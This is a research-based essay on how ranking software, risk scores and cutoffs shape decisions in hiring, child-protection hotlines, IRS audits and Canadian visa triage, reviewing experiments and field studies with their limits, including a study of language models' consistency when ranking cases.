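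The manager's standard of 60 plays the same role as the fallback in Romer and Rosenthal's model. It protects her only if she rates the options herself. If she takes the software's score as her rating, the controller can give an option worth 40 a score of 70, and her standard no longer limits how bad an option she will accept. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related point that turning merit into a score already involves discretionary choices about what to measure.

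*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) shows how much a minimum standard can guarantee in general. In its model, an agent examines a number of options and shows the decision-maker just one, which she can accept or reject without seeing the others. If she knows how many options the agent examined and how good such options tend to be, she can announce a standard that secures at least half of what she would expect from searching through them all herself, however badly the agent's interests conflict with hers. In many situations she can secure more than half.

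The guarantee depends on the agent seeing all the options before proposing one. *Delegated Online Search* (2022) considers an agent, such as a head-hunter, who must accept or reject each candidate on arrival. In the worst case, the decision-maker's share of the ideal result is roughly inversely proportional to the number of candidates. An employer that fills posts on a rolling basis may therefore get much less protection from a minimum standard than one that waits for a closing date.

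### What narrows the range

**A cheaper new search.** The manager's standard of 60 need not be arbitrary. Suppose a new search brings her one applicant at a time, without going through the ranker, and any rating from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If she already has a 60, the next applicant has a 40% chance of being better, and by 20 points on average. The expected gain is 8 points, so 60 is the right standard if each new applicant costs her the equivalent of 8 points in time and delay. The general rule, which Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, take from earlier work on search, is to find the value s at which

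E[(X − s)⁺] = c

Here X is the unknown rating of the next applicant, c is the cost of seeing one more, and the left-hand side is the average amount by which X exceeds s, counting any shortfall as zero. If the cost falls from 8 points to 2, the standard rises from 60 to 80, and the controller's range shrinks from 35 points to 15. At a cost of half a point, the range is only 5 points, from 90 to 95.

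A second source of recommendations can limit the controller's power. Suppose a colleague recommends someone whom the manager rates at 85. The controller now has to list someone at least as good to keep control of the choice, so the range becomes 85 to 95. In *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023) prove a similar result for competing agents who know what the others have found. To win, the agent with the best option must offer the decision-maker at least as much as the runner-up could. This protection depends on how good the second source's options are, and it can be almost worthless if one agent has far better options than the others. Two rankers that rely on the same badly parsed résumés may also leave out the same people.

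**Random additions.** The company could add a few applications to the list at random from those the ranker left off. Suppose the pool contains a thousand applicants with ratings spread evenly from 0 to 95. If the controller wants to get an applicant rated 60 hired, this now works only if none of the additions is rated higher. The chance of that is about 10% with five additions and about 1% with ten. With ten additions, the worst list the controller can get away with produces a hire rated about 86 on average, compared with 60 without them.

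The same ten additions do less to stop someone who wants a 90 hired instead of the 95, an attempt that succeeds about 58% of the time. Random additions are good at preventing bad hires but poor at preventing favouritism among strong candidates. They also depend on good applicants being common. If only one applicant in a hundred rates above 60, ten additions have less than a 10% chance of including one. Companies most need a ranker for pools like this.

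### Steering and error

All of this assumes that whoever controls the options wants a particular outcome. The setters in the political models want a bigger budget or a particular policy, and Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has a favourite project. A ranking program may just be inaccurate, with nobody using it to pursue an aim. In that case, the range from 60 to 95 describes what somebody could do with the list, which may be very different from what happens.

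Suppose the ranker is so bad that its top 100 from the same pool of a thousand are effectively a random draw. The best of them will rate about 94 on average, so the manager loses about one point compared with a perfect list. Random error does her little harm because a list of 100 is long enough to include some good people by chance. Someone deliberately steering her choice could make her lose 35 points by removing all the good people from the list.

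The random list harms the best applicant more than it harms the company. She has only a 10% chance that anyone reads her file. If no one does, the company loses little because it hires someone nearly as good, but she loses a job she would have had.

Errors that all run in one direction can harm the manager as much as steering does. If the software cannot read foreign degrees, and every candidate who rates above 70 has a foreign degree, the manager ends up with a candidate who rates 70 and loses 25 points without anybody intending it.

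The power to steer and the damage from error therefore need to be measured separately. The power to steer is how much someone could change who gets hired by changing the list. The damage from error is the gap between the person the manager hired and the best person she could have hired, and measuring it requires reading some of the files below the cutoff. A perfectly accurate ranker may do no damage and still leave the administrator who can change its settings with the full 35 points of control.

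Making the ranker more accurate reduces the damage from error but can make steering easier. A controller who is unsure how the manager will rate applicants has to choose ones he expects her to rate well above 60, because the manager would reopen the search if she rated one at 57. If he can predict her ratings better, he can safely choose applicants closer to 60.

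## How rankings shape hiring choices that people still make

The manager in the last example rated every applicant on her list accurately, so the software could affect her choice only by changing who was on it. Real recruiters read quickly, get tired and may be influenced by what the software shows them. Even when a recruiter makes the final decision, hiring software can influence it in four ways: by supplying the criteria, removing applicants below a cutoff, ordering the rest, and showing a score or recommendation beside each name.

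One product may both order applicants and show match scores. If a recruiter hires mostly from the top of its list, the top applicants may be better, she may have stopped reading partway down, or a "92% match" label may have impressed her. To separate these explanations, researchers have to run an experiment that changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

| Influence | What to change | What to keep the same |
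|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The job description or rubric | The applicants |
| Cutoff | Whether applicants below it reach a reader | The criteria and the way readers judge |
| Order | Each applicant's position | The applicants and any scores on the screen |
| Score or recommendation | What the screen shows beside each name | The applicants and their order |

An employer could test a cutoff by sending a random sample of rejected applications to reviewers who don't know that the software rejected them. It could also compare applicants just above the cutoff with those just below, who should be nearly alike, though it would learn little about people far down the list. Outsiders can't run either test without the employer's records, which makes it harder to challenge automated screening in court, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit against a maker of hiring software.

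### Position on the list

Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023), in *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, drew on earlier work with the human-resources staff of a large European company. The staff could sort applicants by fields such as last name, and aimed to spend one minute on each applicant. Some searches covered the whole pool and others only part of it. The staff mainly wanted to find people who met the minimum requirements.

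When a recruiter stops reading once she has enough acceptable applicants, the ranking works as a cutoff. If one applicant in four meets the requirements and she needs ten, she will stop after 40 applications on average, so an outstanding applicant ranked 200th has almost no chance of being considered.

Order can also change how a recruiter judges the applications she does read. Alvarez and colleagues simulated a screener who becomes less consistent as she tires. They found that she can meet a quota for a protected group and still treat similar applicants differently because of where they stand in the list. The simulations don't measure how often this happens, but Alvarez and colleagues also cite a study of college admissions officers in which the same applicant did better after a run of weak applicants than after strong ones.

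To distinguish candidates people rejected from those they never read about, researchers can make the whole list easy to read. The experiment in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) showed participants ten candidates without making them scroll, so that people would probably examine all ten.

Estimates from a live system's records tend to overstate the effect of position, because the software puts better candidates higher. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes how a company that helps customers find professionals swapped some search results at random. Position had a large effect on whom customers contacted, but a much smaller one than the company had estimated from earlier, non-randomized data.

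Expert readers and people with a lot at stake also respond to order, though the two studies described here looked at choices of papers and jobs, not of people. Novarese and Wilson (2013), in *Being in the Right Place*, randomized the order of new economics papers in email alerts. Readers favoured the paper at the top, and neither fatigue nor a belief that the best papers came first could explain it. Ajzenman, Elacqua and colleagues, in *Order Effects and Employment Decisions*, studied teachers in Ecuador who were choosing jobs on a national platform. The platform listed hard-to-staff schools first for some of the teachers, and the order influenced their choices.

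In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) asked 142 people, recruited online in Europe, to shortlist candidates for ten jobs. For each job, participants chose one or three candidates from a list of ten or twenty. The researchers ordered the lists using ratings from other online workers, who had judged how well each profile fitted the job without seeing names, employers or universities.

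If neither position nor suitability mattered, half the choices would come from the bottom half of the list. Participants made 18% of their choices from the bottom half in jobs whose candidates differed widely in suitability, and 31% in jobs whose candidates the researchers had designed to be about equally suitable. The 31% is the better guide to the effect of position, because participants had little reason on merit to prefer the top half. It is still imperfect, because small differences in the ratings helped set the order.

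A cleaner comparison is between two orderings of the same candidates. Candidates with non-European names were 22% less likely to be shortlisted than those with European names when the list favoured European names, and 1% less likely when it favoured non-European names. Reordering almost closed the gap but didn't reverse it. Participants' own preferences may have played a part. Wording may have too, since the profiles of recent migrants used less common job terms and got lower ratings even with names and employers hidden.

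Participants also made more of their choices from the bottom half of the list when they could see full profiles without clicking (27%) than when they had to click for details (22%). Telling them that an AI had selected the list from 100 applicants made no significant difference.

These participants were not recruiters, and none had to read more than twenty profiles at a time. A professional with 400 profiles might rely on the order more, or might read more carefully because the hire matters to her. Fabris and colleagues also watched 12 experienced recruiters do a version of the task. Most read from the top down, but four said that the ranking would not affect their choice. Most also wrongly assumed that the software had sorted the list by years of experience or by the number of matching skills. A recruiter who wants an experienced candidate might therefore stop reading early, in the mistaken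 belief that the most experienced people are at the top.

### Recommendations with a built-in bias

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested recommendations from simulated hiring software whose racial bias they set. They analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 Americans recruited online. The jobs came from 16 occupations, eight with high pay and status, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and eight with low pay and status, such as housekeeper and usher.

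For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified. Two of them were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers dropped any decision in which a participant chose him. Each remaining decision therefore included two people from one racial group and one from the other, and the researchers measured how often white candidates were in the majority.

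ChatGPT wrote the work histories. Forty people rated them, and for each job the researchers used the four rated most similar in quality. They then added names and memberships of student and ethnic associations to signal race. All the candidates were men.

Participants first chose candidates without AI. In three more rounds, in random order, the software treated the groups equally, moderately favoured one group, or recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. The researchers took the moderate levels from bias they had measured in three real language models. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose a majority of white candidates.

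| What the software recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Nothing (no AI) | 49% | 41% |
| Mostly non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates, and neutral recommendations made no significant difference. When the software recommended only white or only non-white candidates for a high-status job, participants chose the recommended group about 90% of the time. On Dahl's measure, recommending only white candidates had an M of 0.41 compared with no recommendation. The evidence is strongest for these extreme cases, because a few comparisons involving moderate bias were not statistically significant.

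Participants' own accounts did not reliably show how much the software influenced them. Some said that its recommendations had not been important to them. In the extreme rounds, software that matched racial stereotypes shifted this group's choices by only 4 percentage points on average, but software that contradicted the stereotypes shifted them by 49 points.

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how closely people associate racial groups with high or low status by timing how fast they sort words and pictures. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could raise the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs, by 13%.

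The statistical support for this is thin. The order of the tasks interacted significantly with the job's status, but no individual comparison was significant. The interaction also did not involve the software's recommendation, so it is weak evidence that such a test helps people resist biased software. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices either.

The experiment has other limits. The participants were not professional recruiters, though many had a little hiring experience. The candidates were almost equally good, so following the software did not lower the quality of the choice, and people might give a recommendation less weight if another applicant were plainly better. The résumés were also artificial, which may affect human readers less than software, since some models favour AI-written résumés.

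The most important detail for agenda-setting is that all five résumés stayed on the screen, so the experiment measured influence over how people judge a fixed set of options. A recommendation gives control over the set itself only if readers stop considering the people it leaves out. Participants could reject the software's advice, and about one in ten did even in the extreme rounds for high-status jobs, but they could not have chosen a candidate whom the software had removed.

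### Criteria that software writes

Software can also influence a choice before anyone applies. For *Resume-ing Control*, Sajel Surati, Rosanna Bellini and Emily Black interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals between September and December 2025. The interviewees overwhelmingly believed they had the final say, and many described AI as help with minor tasks.

One director of recruitment said his company did not use AI for "real decisions in hiring". But his team uses Google's Gemini to transcribe its conversations with hiring managers about a job and pick out the themes. The team then uses AI to generate interview questions and rubrics, which list what interviewers should assess. He said the results needed little further work. Once, his staff used a rubric without checking it, and the seventh item, which should not have been there, distorted how they ranked the candidates.

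Reading every application would not prevent this kind of error, because a careful recruiter can consider all thousand applicants and still apply a standard nobody meant to set.

Generative AI also wrote summaries of candidates. One recruiter asked it to summarize each interview and put the summary in the file for the hiring manager. Hardly anyone went back to the full transcript.

Not everyone deferred to the software. One recruiter said she did not trust AI at all for screening. In another case, ChatGPT widened a chief executive's choice by shortlisting an applicant she might have excluded. She had been reluctant to hire the applicant, whom a member of her team already knew, but the applicant did well in the assessments and got the job.

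The interviews cannot show whether any rubric or summary changed who got a job. Testing that would require judging the same applicants with a human-written rubric, which might also contain a bad item. The interviews also cannot show how common these practices are, because the researchers looked for people who used generative AI. They contacted 560 people on LinkedIn and interviewed 19 of them, plus three found in other ways. The interviewees described past work from memory, and three of the 22 withheld details because of company policy.

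The recruiters' feeling of control also does not show that they had control. The participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment who called the recommendations unimportant give reason to doubt that they did.

### Recruiters who can search for themselves

Professional recruiters do not always reproduce the bias of their software. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 jobs over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters look for people to contact about a vacancy. For each job, software recommends 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can check this list, search the database themselves, or do both.

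Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women in the database were selected by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means the rates were equal. To calculate the ratio for the software alone, they treated its top recommendations as its selections, using the same number of candidates as the recruiter contacted.

| Group of candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations | 0.699 |
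| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| People contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.854 |

Recruiters working with the software produced the most balanced result. Most of the improvement came from the searches they ran themselves after checking the list. The ratio was 0.876 in those searches and 0.791 among the people they contacted from the list.

But recruiters decided when to check the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed or which industry it was in. The difference between 0.813 and 0.854 may therefore reflect the jobs rather than the combination of human and software. Comparing the software's recommendations with the recruiters' choices only on jobs where recruiters checked the list avoids this problem. On those jobs, the software's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 and the recruiters' choices from the same list had a ratio of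 0.791, so the recruiters corrected part of the imbalance.

The ratio compares women and men across the whole database, not just those qualified for each job, so it cannot show how much of the remaining gap is unfair. Mesut Kaya also works for Jobindex.

Several differences between the studies may explain why the Danish result differs from Wilson and colleagues'. Jobindex's recruiters were professionals, the study measured gender rather than race, and the search results hid names and photographs. The recruiters also looked at about 106 CVs per job and could leave the recommended list at any time, while the people in the American experiment had five résumés and four minutes. Whoever controls the recommendations at Jobindex has limited agenda-setting power, because recruiters have another way to find candidates and use it.

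### Better shortlists and the people left off them

Software can also help recruiters choose better candidates. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the four authors work. The platform's software interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, rates their skills and writes a report for recruiters.

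In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four kinds of technical job had completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned them to two sets of recruiters. One set saw résumés and a résumé score, and the other also saw the interview reports. A hiring manager who did not know about the experiment then interviewed everyone on the shortlists. Of the candidates shortlisted with the reports, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without them, a gain of 17.5 percentage points.

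The second experiment tested the AI interview as part of normal hiring. The researchers randomly assigned 25,536 of 34,493 applicants for a junior engineering job to a process that began with an invitation to the interview. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each process, and 54% of those from the AI process passed the final interview, compared with 34% of those from the ordinary process.

The gains are large but uncertain, because only 140 people reached the final stage in the first experiment and 70 in the second. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 34 points in the first and from about −3 to 43 in the second. Adjusting for applicants' characteristics makes both gains larger. The AI process in the second experiment also started with almost three times as many applicants, which could account for 4.5 points of the gain, according to one of the researchers' simulations. The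 study did not measure whether applicants who passed the interview went on to do the job well.

The improvement may have come from checking the skills that applicants listed on their résumés. In the second experiment, the software rated about 21% of the people who completed the interview "Not Familiar" with a required skill they had listed. An independent expert reviewed 60 of the interviews and agreed with the software on 96% of the skills. In the first experiment, recruiters who saw the reports chose people who had lower résumé scores but demonstrated better skills.

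The reports changed who got through, apparently for the better. The second experiment also shows how few people recruiters seriously considered. Of the 25,536 applicants invited to the AI interview, 19,133 did not complete it. Recruiters could still have shortlisted them but in practice did not consider them. The platform gave a pass label to 287 of those who finished, and recruiters concentrated on that group, about 1% of those invited. No rule excluded the other applicants, but recruiters treated the label much like a cutoff.

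Nobody knows how many of the 19,133 were good engineers. Aka and colleagues found that, after controlling for résumé scores and other characteristics, applicants' predicted interview performance was not significantly related to whether they dropped out. They also cite a randomized experiment by Avery and others, in which a different kind of AI-assessed interview put off the most qualified applicants and women in particular. Aka and colleagues estimate that the applicants who stayed spent a combined 53 hours or so for each hour that recruiters saved.

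Whoever sets the conditions for micro1's pass label has agenda-setting power, even if the AI process improved selection. The label required, among other things, two years of relevant experience and at least a mid-level rating in all three required skills. Someone with eighteen months' experience could not get it, however well she did in the interview. If an administrator dropped the experience condition, more people would get the label and recruiters would probably start considering them.

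Success can increase this power, because recruiters who see that labelled candidates usually do well have good reason to ignore the rest. Aka and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and others in which managers who overrode a job-test score hired people who stayed for less time. However, recruiters who look only at labelled candidates would notice if those candidates began to fail the final interview, but not if the label began to miss better ones.

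## Cases that public agencies never open

An employer that overlooks a good engineer can usually hire another, but if a child-protection agency overlooks a report, a child may stay in danger. The second case is close to a literal nondecision, since the problem exists and somebody may have reported it, but the agency opens no inquiry because the case scored low.

Public agencies leave many cases unopened, with or without software. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, calculated from Californian records for 2014 to 2019 that most first-time confirmed victims of maltreatment had already been the subject of a report that nobody investigated.

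### Refused, delayed or never opened

An agency that refuses a request has made a decision and usually has to tell the person about it. Applicants refused a Canadian visitor visa receive written reasons, can ask for reconsideration and can go to the Federal Court, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*.

Someone whose case is delayed has less recourse than someone who has been refused, because she has no refusal to appeal. She also may not know whether her file is waiting because of its score or because the office is busy. A court can sometimes order an agency to decide, but only once the delay has become unreasonable.

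If an agency never opens a case, the people concerned may not know that it considered one. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, families often never learn that someone reported them if staff decide not to investigate. The parents would rarely want to appeal that decision, and a child who might want to may be too young to do so.

A low score can lead to any of these results. It can also reduce the help people get after an agency opens their case. This can happen with Spain's VioGén, which scores the danger to women who report abuse by a partner, and with Austria's scoring of jobseekers.

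### Why a ranker's misses stay out of its own records

An agency learns whether a child was in danger mainly by investigating. Its records therefore contain outcomes for the cases it opened and little or nothing about the rest. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. It also affects bail, where a court finds out whether a released defendant comes back for trial but not whether a jailed one would have. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang therefore had to develop new methods to evaluate bail decisions for their paper *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*.

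In a hypothetical example, a hotline receives 1,000 reports, each about one child. Software scores each report mainly on the family's past contact with the agency, and staff investigate the 100 with the highest scores.

| | Investigated | Never opened |
|---|---|---|
| In danger, family known to the agency | 80 | 0 |
| In danger, family new to the agency | 0 | 60 |
| Not in danger | 20 | 840 |

The agency confirms danger in 80 of its 100 investigations. If it assumes that the unopened cases were harmless, it counts 980 of 1,000 results as correct, an accuracy of 98%. The true accuracy is 92%, which is still high even though the software missed all 60 endangered children in families the agency did not know. Those children are 43% of all the children in danger.

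Retraining the software on these records may lower the scores of new families even further, because the records contain no confirmed case from such a family. The agency will learn of some of the 60 children later, through another report or an injury, but by then they will have spent longer in danger.

The agency could estimate how many endangered children it misses by investigating a random sample of low-scoring cases. Of 90 such cases, about six would involve a child in danger, and multiplying by ten would give a fair estimate of the total. A sample of ten could mislead, since it would include no endangered child about half the time. Unlike rereading a job application, this check sends investigators into the homes of families, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

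### Tax returns that nobody audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns for research. These audits show how much tax people underpay on returns that the agency would not normally select. That group is very large, because officials do not examine most returns.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), a Stanford-led study by Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith, Thomas Hertz and colleagues, used these random audits. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the team estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it did not use race to select returns.

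Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. Higher underpayment by Black claimants did not explain the gap. When the team simulated choosing audits to find as much underpaid tax as possible, Black claimants were not selected at a higher rate.

Other aims did produce a gap in the simulations: avoiding audits that find nothing wrong, looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of all underpaid tax, and limiting the number of complicated returns audited. Each can sound sensible to a manager with few experienced auditors. A doubtful claim for a child is cheap to check by post, while hidden business income takes skill and time to uncover. The choice of what the score predicts therefore determines which taxpayers the agency leaves alone, even if the predictions are accurate.

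In May 2023 Danny Werfel, then head of the IRS, told the Senate that the agency's initial research supported the finding. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce postal audits of this credit and some others, and change how it selected them. Because these audits were the main source of the gap, cutting them should narrow it even if the scores stay the same.

Unlike a child in danger whose case an agency never opens, a taxpayer whose return the IRS never examines has no reason to complain. The loss falls on the public and on the people the IRS audits instead.

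### Child-protection scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has scored calls to its child-abuse hotline since 2016. Its Family Screening Tool uses public records about a family to give call screeners a score from 1 to 20. The tool recommends an investigation by default for the highest scores, but supervisors make the final decision.

According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the county's human-services department, the tool's first version predicted both whether someone would report a family again and whether the agency would remove the child from home. Later versions predict only removal, because families can attract repeated reports for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect.

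Removal from the home is a firmer sign of danger, but it depends on the agency's own choices, because an agency seldom removes a child whose family it has not investigated. A child who is hurt at home after the agency closed the report will either be missing from the data or look the same as a child who was safe.

The county also commissioned an evaluation, described in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). It compared trends before and after the tool's introduction, a weaker method than a randomized trial because other things may have changed at the same time. According to Grimon and Mills, this work found smaller racial disparities in what the agency did and less clear effects on children's welfare.

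Grimon and Mills ran a randomized trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022, with 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. They read each allegation aloud, looked up the family's history and had to agree on whether to investigate. They investigated about 30% of reports.

For a random selection of households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove the child within two years. The score summarized the family's past contact with the agency and did not account for the new allegation. Teams wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Households that were reported again kept their original assignment, so teams never saw scores for the control group during the trial.

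The researchers measured harm using hospital records from the whole state. These records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families, so they avoid much of the selective-labels problem, but they miss harm that never brings a child to a hospital.

Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1% on this index fell by about 60%, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

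These results are encouraging but somewhat fragile. The effect on the index is only just statistically significant by the usual test, and the researchers specified the index's six parts in advance but not the index itself. The estimated fall in injuries has also shrunk since a January 2025 version of the paper, in which Grimon and Mills reported 29%.

In the trial, the score did not change the overall rate of investigation, and teams were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. Without the score, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers accounted for risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, with no detectable increase in harm. These results are almost the opposite of what critics of such tools expected, which was that workers would follow the score,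 watch poor and Black families more closely and neglect the rest. But only about 170 children in the trial were Black, so the finding on racial disparity needs repeating elsewhere.

Grimon and Mills think the score helped because it spared teams from piecing together some of a family's history. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams paid more attention to what had changed and how the new allegation fitted the family's past.

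In these meetings, the team heard the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score, and no cutoff removed reports from the meeting. The trial is therefore good evidence that a score can improve decisions when people still consider every case. It does not show that an agency could safely let the same score choose which reports the team hears. Grimon and Mills estimate that the score alone would have done worse than workers who had it, but they could not test this directly because legal and practical obstacles kept them from including a group of cases decided without people.

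A second trial, which had a different pattern of results, covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. Later reports are a weaker measure than hospital visits because they depend on somebody noticing a problem and calling.

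The two trials make it hard to argue that such scores generally harm children. They give less reason to rely on human judgment as a safeguard in other agencies. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The Colorado workers had information that the score lacked and discussed each case as a group, which may explain why they did better.

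### Canada's visa triage

In 2018, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using software to sort visitor-visa applications from China and India. In January 2022 it extended the sorting to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022). The sequence below comes from official pages, a brief to Parliament by Bellissimo Law Group, and released documents described in Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*.

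1. Rules written by experienced officers pick out complex applications and send them to an officer.
2. A decision tree, a series of either-or questions that software derived from past decisions, sorts the remaining applications by complexity.
3. The system automatically approves the eligibility of routine applicants. Officers assess the eligibility of everyone else.
4. An officer checks every applicant for security and criminal concerns and makes the final decision. The officer can overturn an automatic approval of eligibility.

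The system cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and an officer handles every application at some point. It directly affects processing time. IRCC says routine files can be assessed 87% faster, which helps applicants whom officers would very probably have approved anyway. The time saved may let officers deal with other applications sooner, but the published figure does not show whether this has happened.

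According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the department has officers fully review a share of the applications that the software would approve. This can catch mistaken approvals, but it cannot reveal a prejudice that officers and the software share. If officers used to refuse a certain kind of applicant too often, the decision tree may have learned to treat such applicants as complex, and officers may go on refusing them without anyone finding out whether they would have gone home on time.

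Canada's government requires departments to assess automated decision systems with a questionnaire that has 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it, according to Treasury Board's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the completed questionnaire for visa triage with what applicants wrote online. The completed questionnaire rates the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It mentions bias tests, audit trails and override logs, but repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long answer.

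Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model in 2018 and called the approach "excellent, simple and clear". It liked the transparency of the decision tree but suggested trying more complex models. IRCC kept the tree because it is easier to explain. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in the directive on automated decisions, which took effect in 2019. The review also predates the model that IRCC added in 2022 for every country except China and India.

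Das and colleagues found that the questionnaire gives little detail on which facts about an applicant the system uses, how it defines the levels of complexity or how routing affects what happens to an application. It mentions tests for gender bias but has little on nationality or wealth. They also argue that it leaves out the harm caused by waiting. One Reddit user's application for her parents to visit was refused. She applied again because she was pregnant and wanted them there for the birth in November, so a visa that arrived in January would be of little use to her.

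The evidence about applicants is weaker than the criticism of the documents. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts, but only about 5% fell into groups specific to these visas. The posters did not know how the software had classified them, so their accounts cannot show that the software caused a delay or a refusal.

According to the questionnaire, officers will not know the triage rules or receive the system's analysis. There is good reason to withhold these, since participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment often followed biased recommendations, and an officer who saw "high complexity" on a file might start looking for grounds to refuse. In *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, IRCC says it also keeps the rules from the public to help prevent fraud.

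Officers can still guess part of the result, because if they have to assess an applicant's eligibility in full, the system probably did not approve it. IRCC seems to recognize this danger. According to its *Question Period Note* (2026), it trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. It also sends some approved files for full review, which helps a little if officers cannot tell them from the others.

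Secrecy also hides the discretion of whoever wrote the rules. IRCC's Beijing office wrote the first officer rules for China. Suppose one of those rules sent all unmarried applicants under 30 to a slower queue. Neither the applicants nor the officer who received their files would know about the rule, so they could not object to it. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge a triage classification and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a part.

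It therefore seems sensible to hide the classification from the officer who decides the case, but not to hide the rules from independent reviewers. IRCC says its own lawyers, policy experts, officers and analysts check the rules before use. New Canadian Media reports that no independent review has examined whether the triage produces uneven outcomes.

Some of IRCC's triage tools do not need an impact assessment. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* says the requirement does not apply to tools that neither make nor recommend a decision about a client. The tool that assigns study-permit applications to officers is exempt on this ground. The exemption makes sense only if it doesn't matter to applicants which officer gets their file, or when.

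### Would a language model rank cases consistently?

An agency might ask a language model to rank its cases because the model could read both the new allegation and the family's history. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's judgments are consistent with each other. They used 1,584 assessments of households that needed housing help in St. Louis and 500 emergency-department visits. The models compared two cases at a time and chose which should have priority, and a separate procedure combined these choices into a ranking.

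Sometimes a model put household A before B, B before C, and C before A. No ranking can fit all three answers. The researchers call this a circular triad and measure consistency as

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

where T is the number of circular triads and T_max is the largest number possible. A perfectly consistent judge scores 1. One who tosses a coin for each pair makes about a quarter of all triples circular and scores close to 0.

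The researchers also ran the whole process twice and compared the two rankings. The table restates their results for 698 families as percentages.

| Model | Triples that were circular | Pairs whose order changed between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Qwen | 5.2% | 3.5% |

Llama contradicted itself least within a run, while Qwen gave the most stable ranking. An agency that tested only for contradictions might therefore choose a different model from one that tested only for stability. Even the 6% is far better than chance, but it amounts to more than 14,000 pairs of families. If the money runs out partway down the list, a family near that point may get help in one run and none in the next. Some of this instability arises because each run compared a different random 40% of the pairs to save computing time.

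The written reasons were not always a reliable check either. Some responses named one case as the priority and then gave reasons for choosing the other, so the researchers used a second step to extract the final choice.

All three models have only seven or eight billion parameters and are far weaker than the best current ones, so the percentages may not apply to systems an agency would buy today. The tests work with any model and do not require knowing the right order, but for that reason they cannot detect a consistent mistake, as Pokharel and colleagues point out. A model that always put families without an agency record at the bottom could get a perfect score on both tests and still miss all 60 children in the hotline example.

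## When a triage aid becomes the decision-maker in practice

*De facto delegation* occurs when a person formally decides each case but a score determines the outcome in practice. For example, a clerk at the bank's complaints office may have full authority to close any email or pass it to the fraud team. If she closes every email that scores under 20 and passes on every email that scores over 80, the score determines what happens to those emails.

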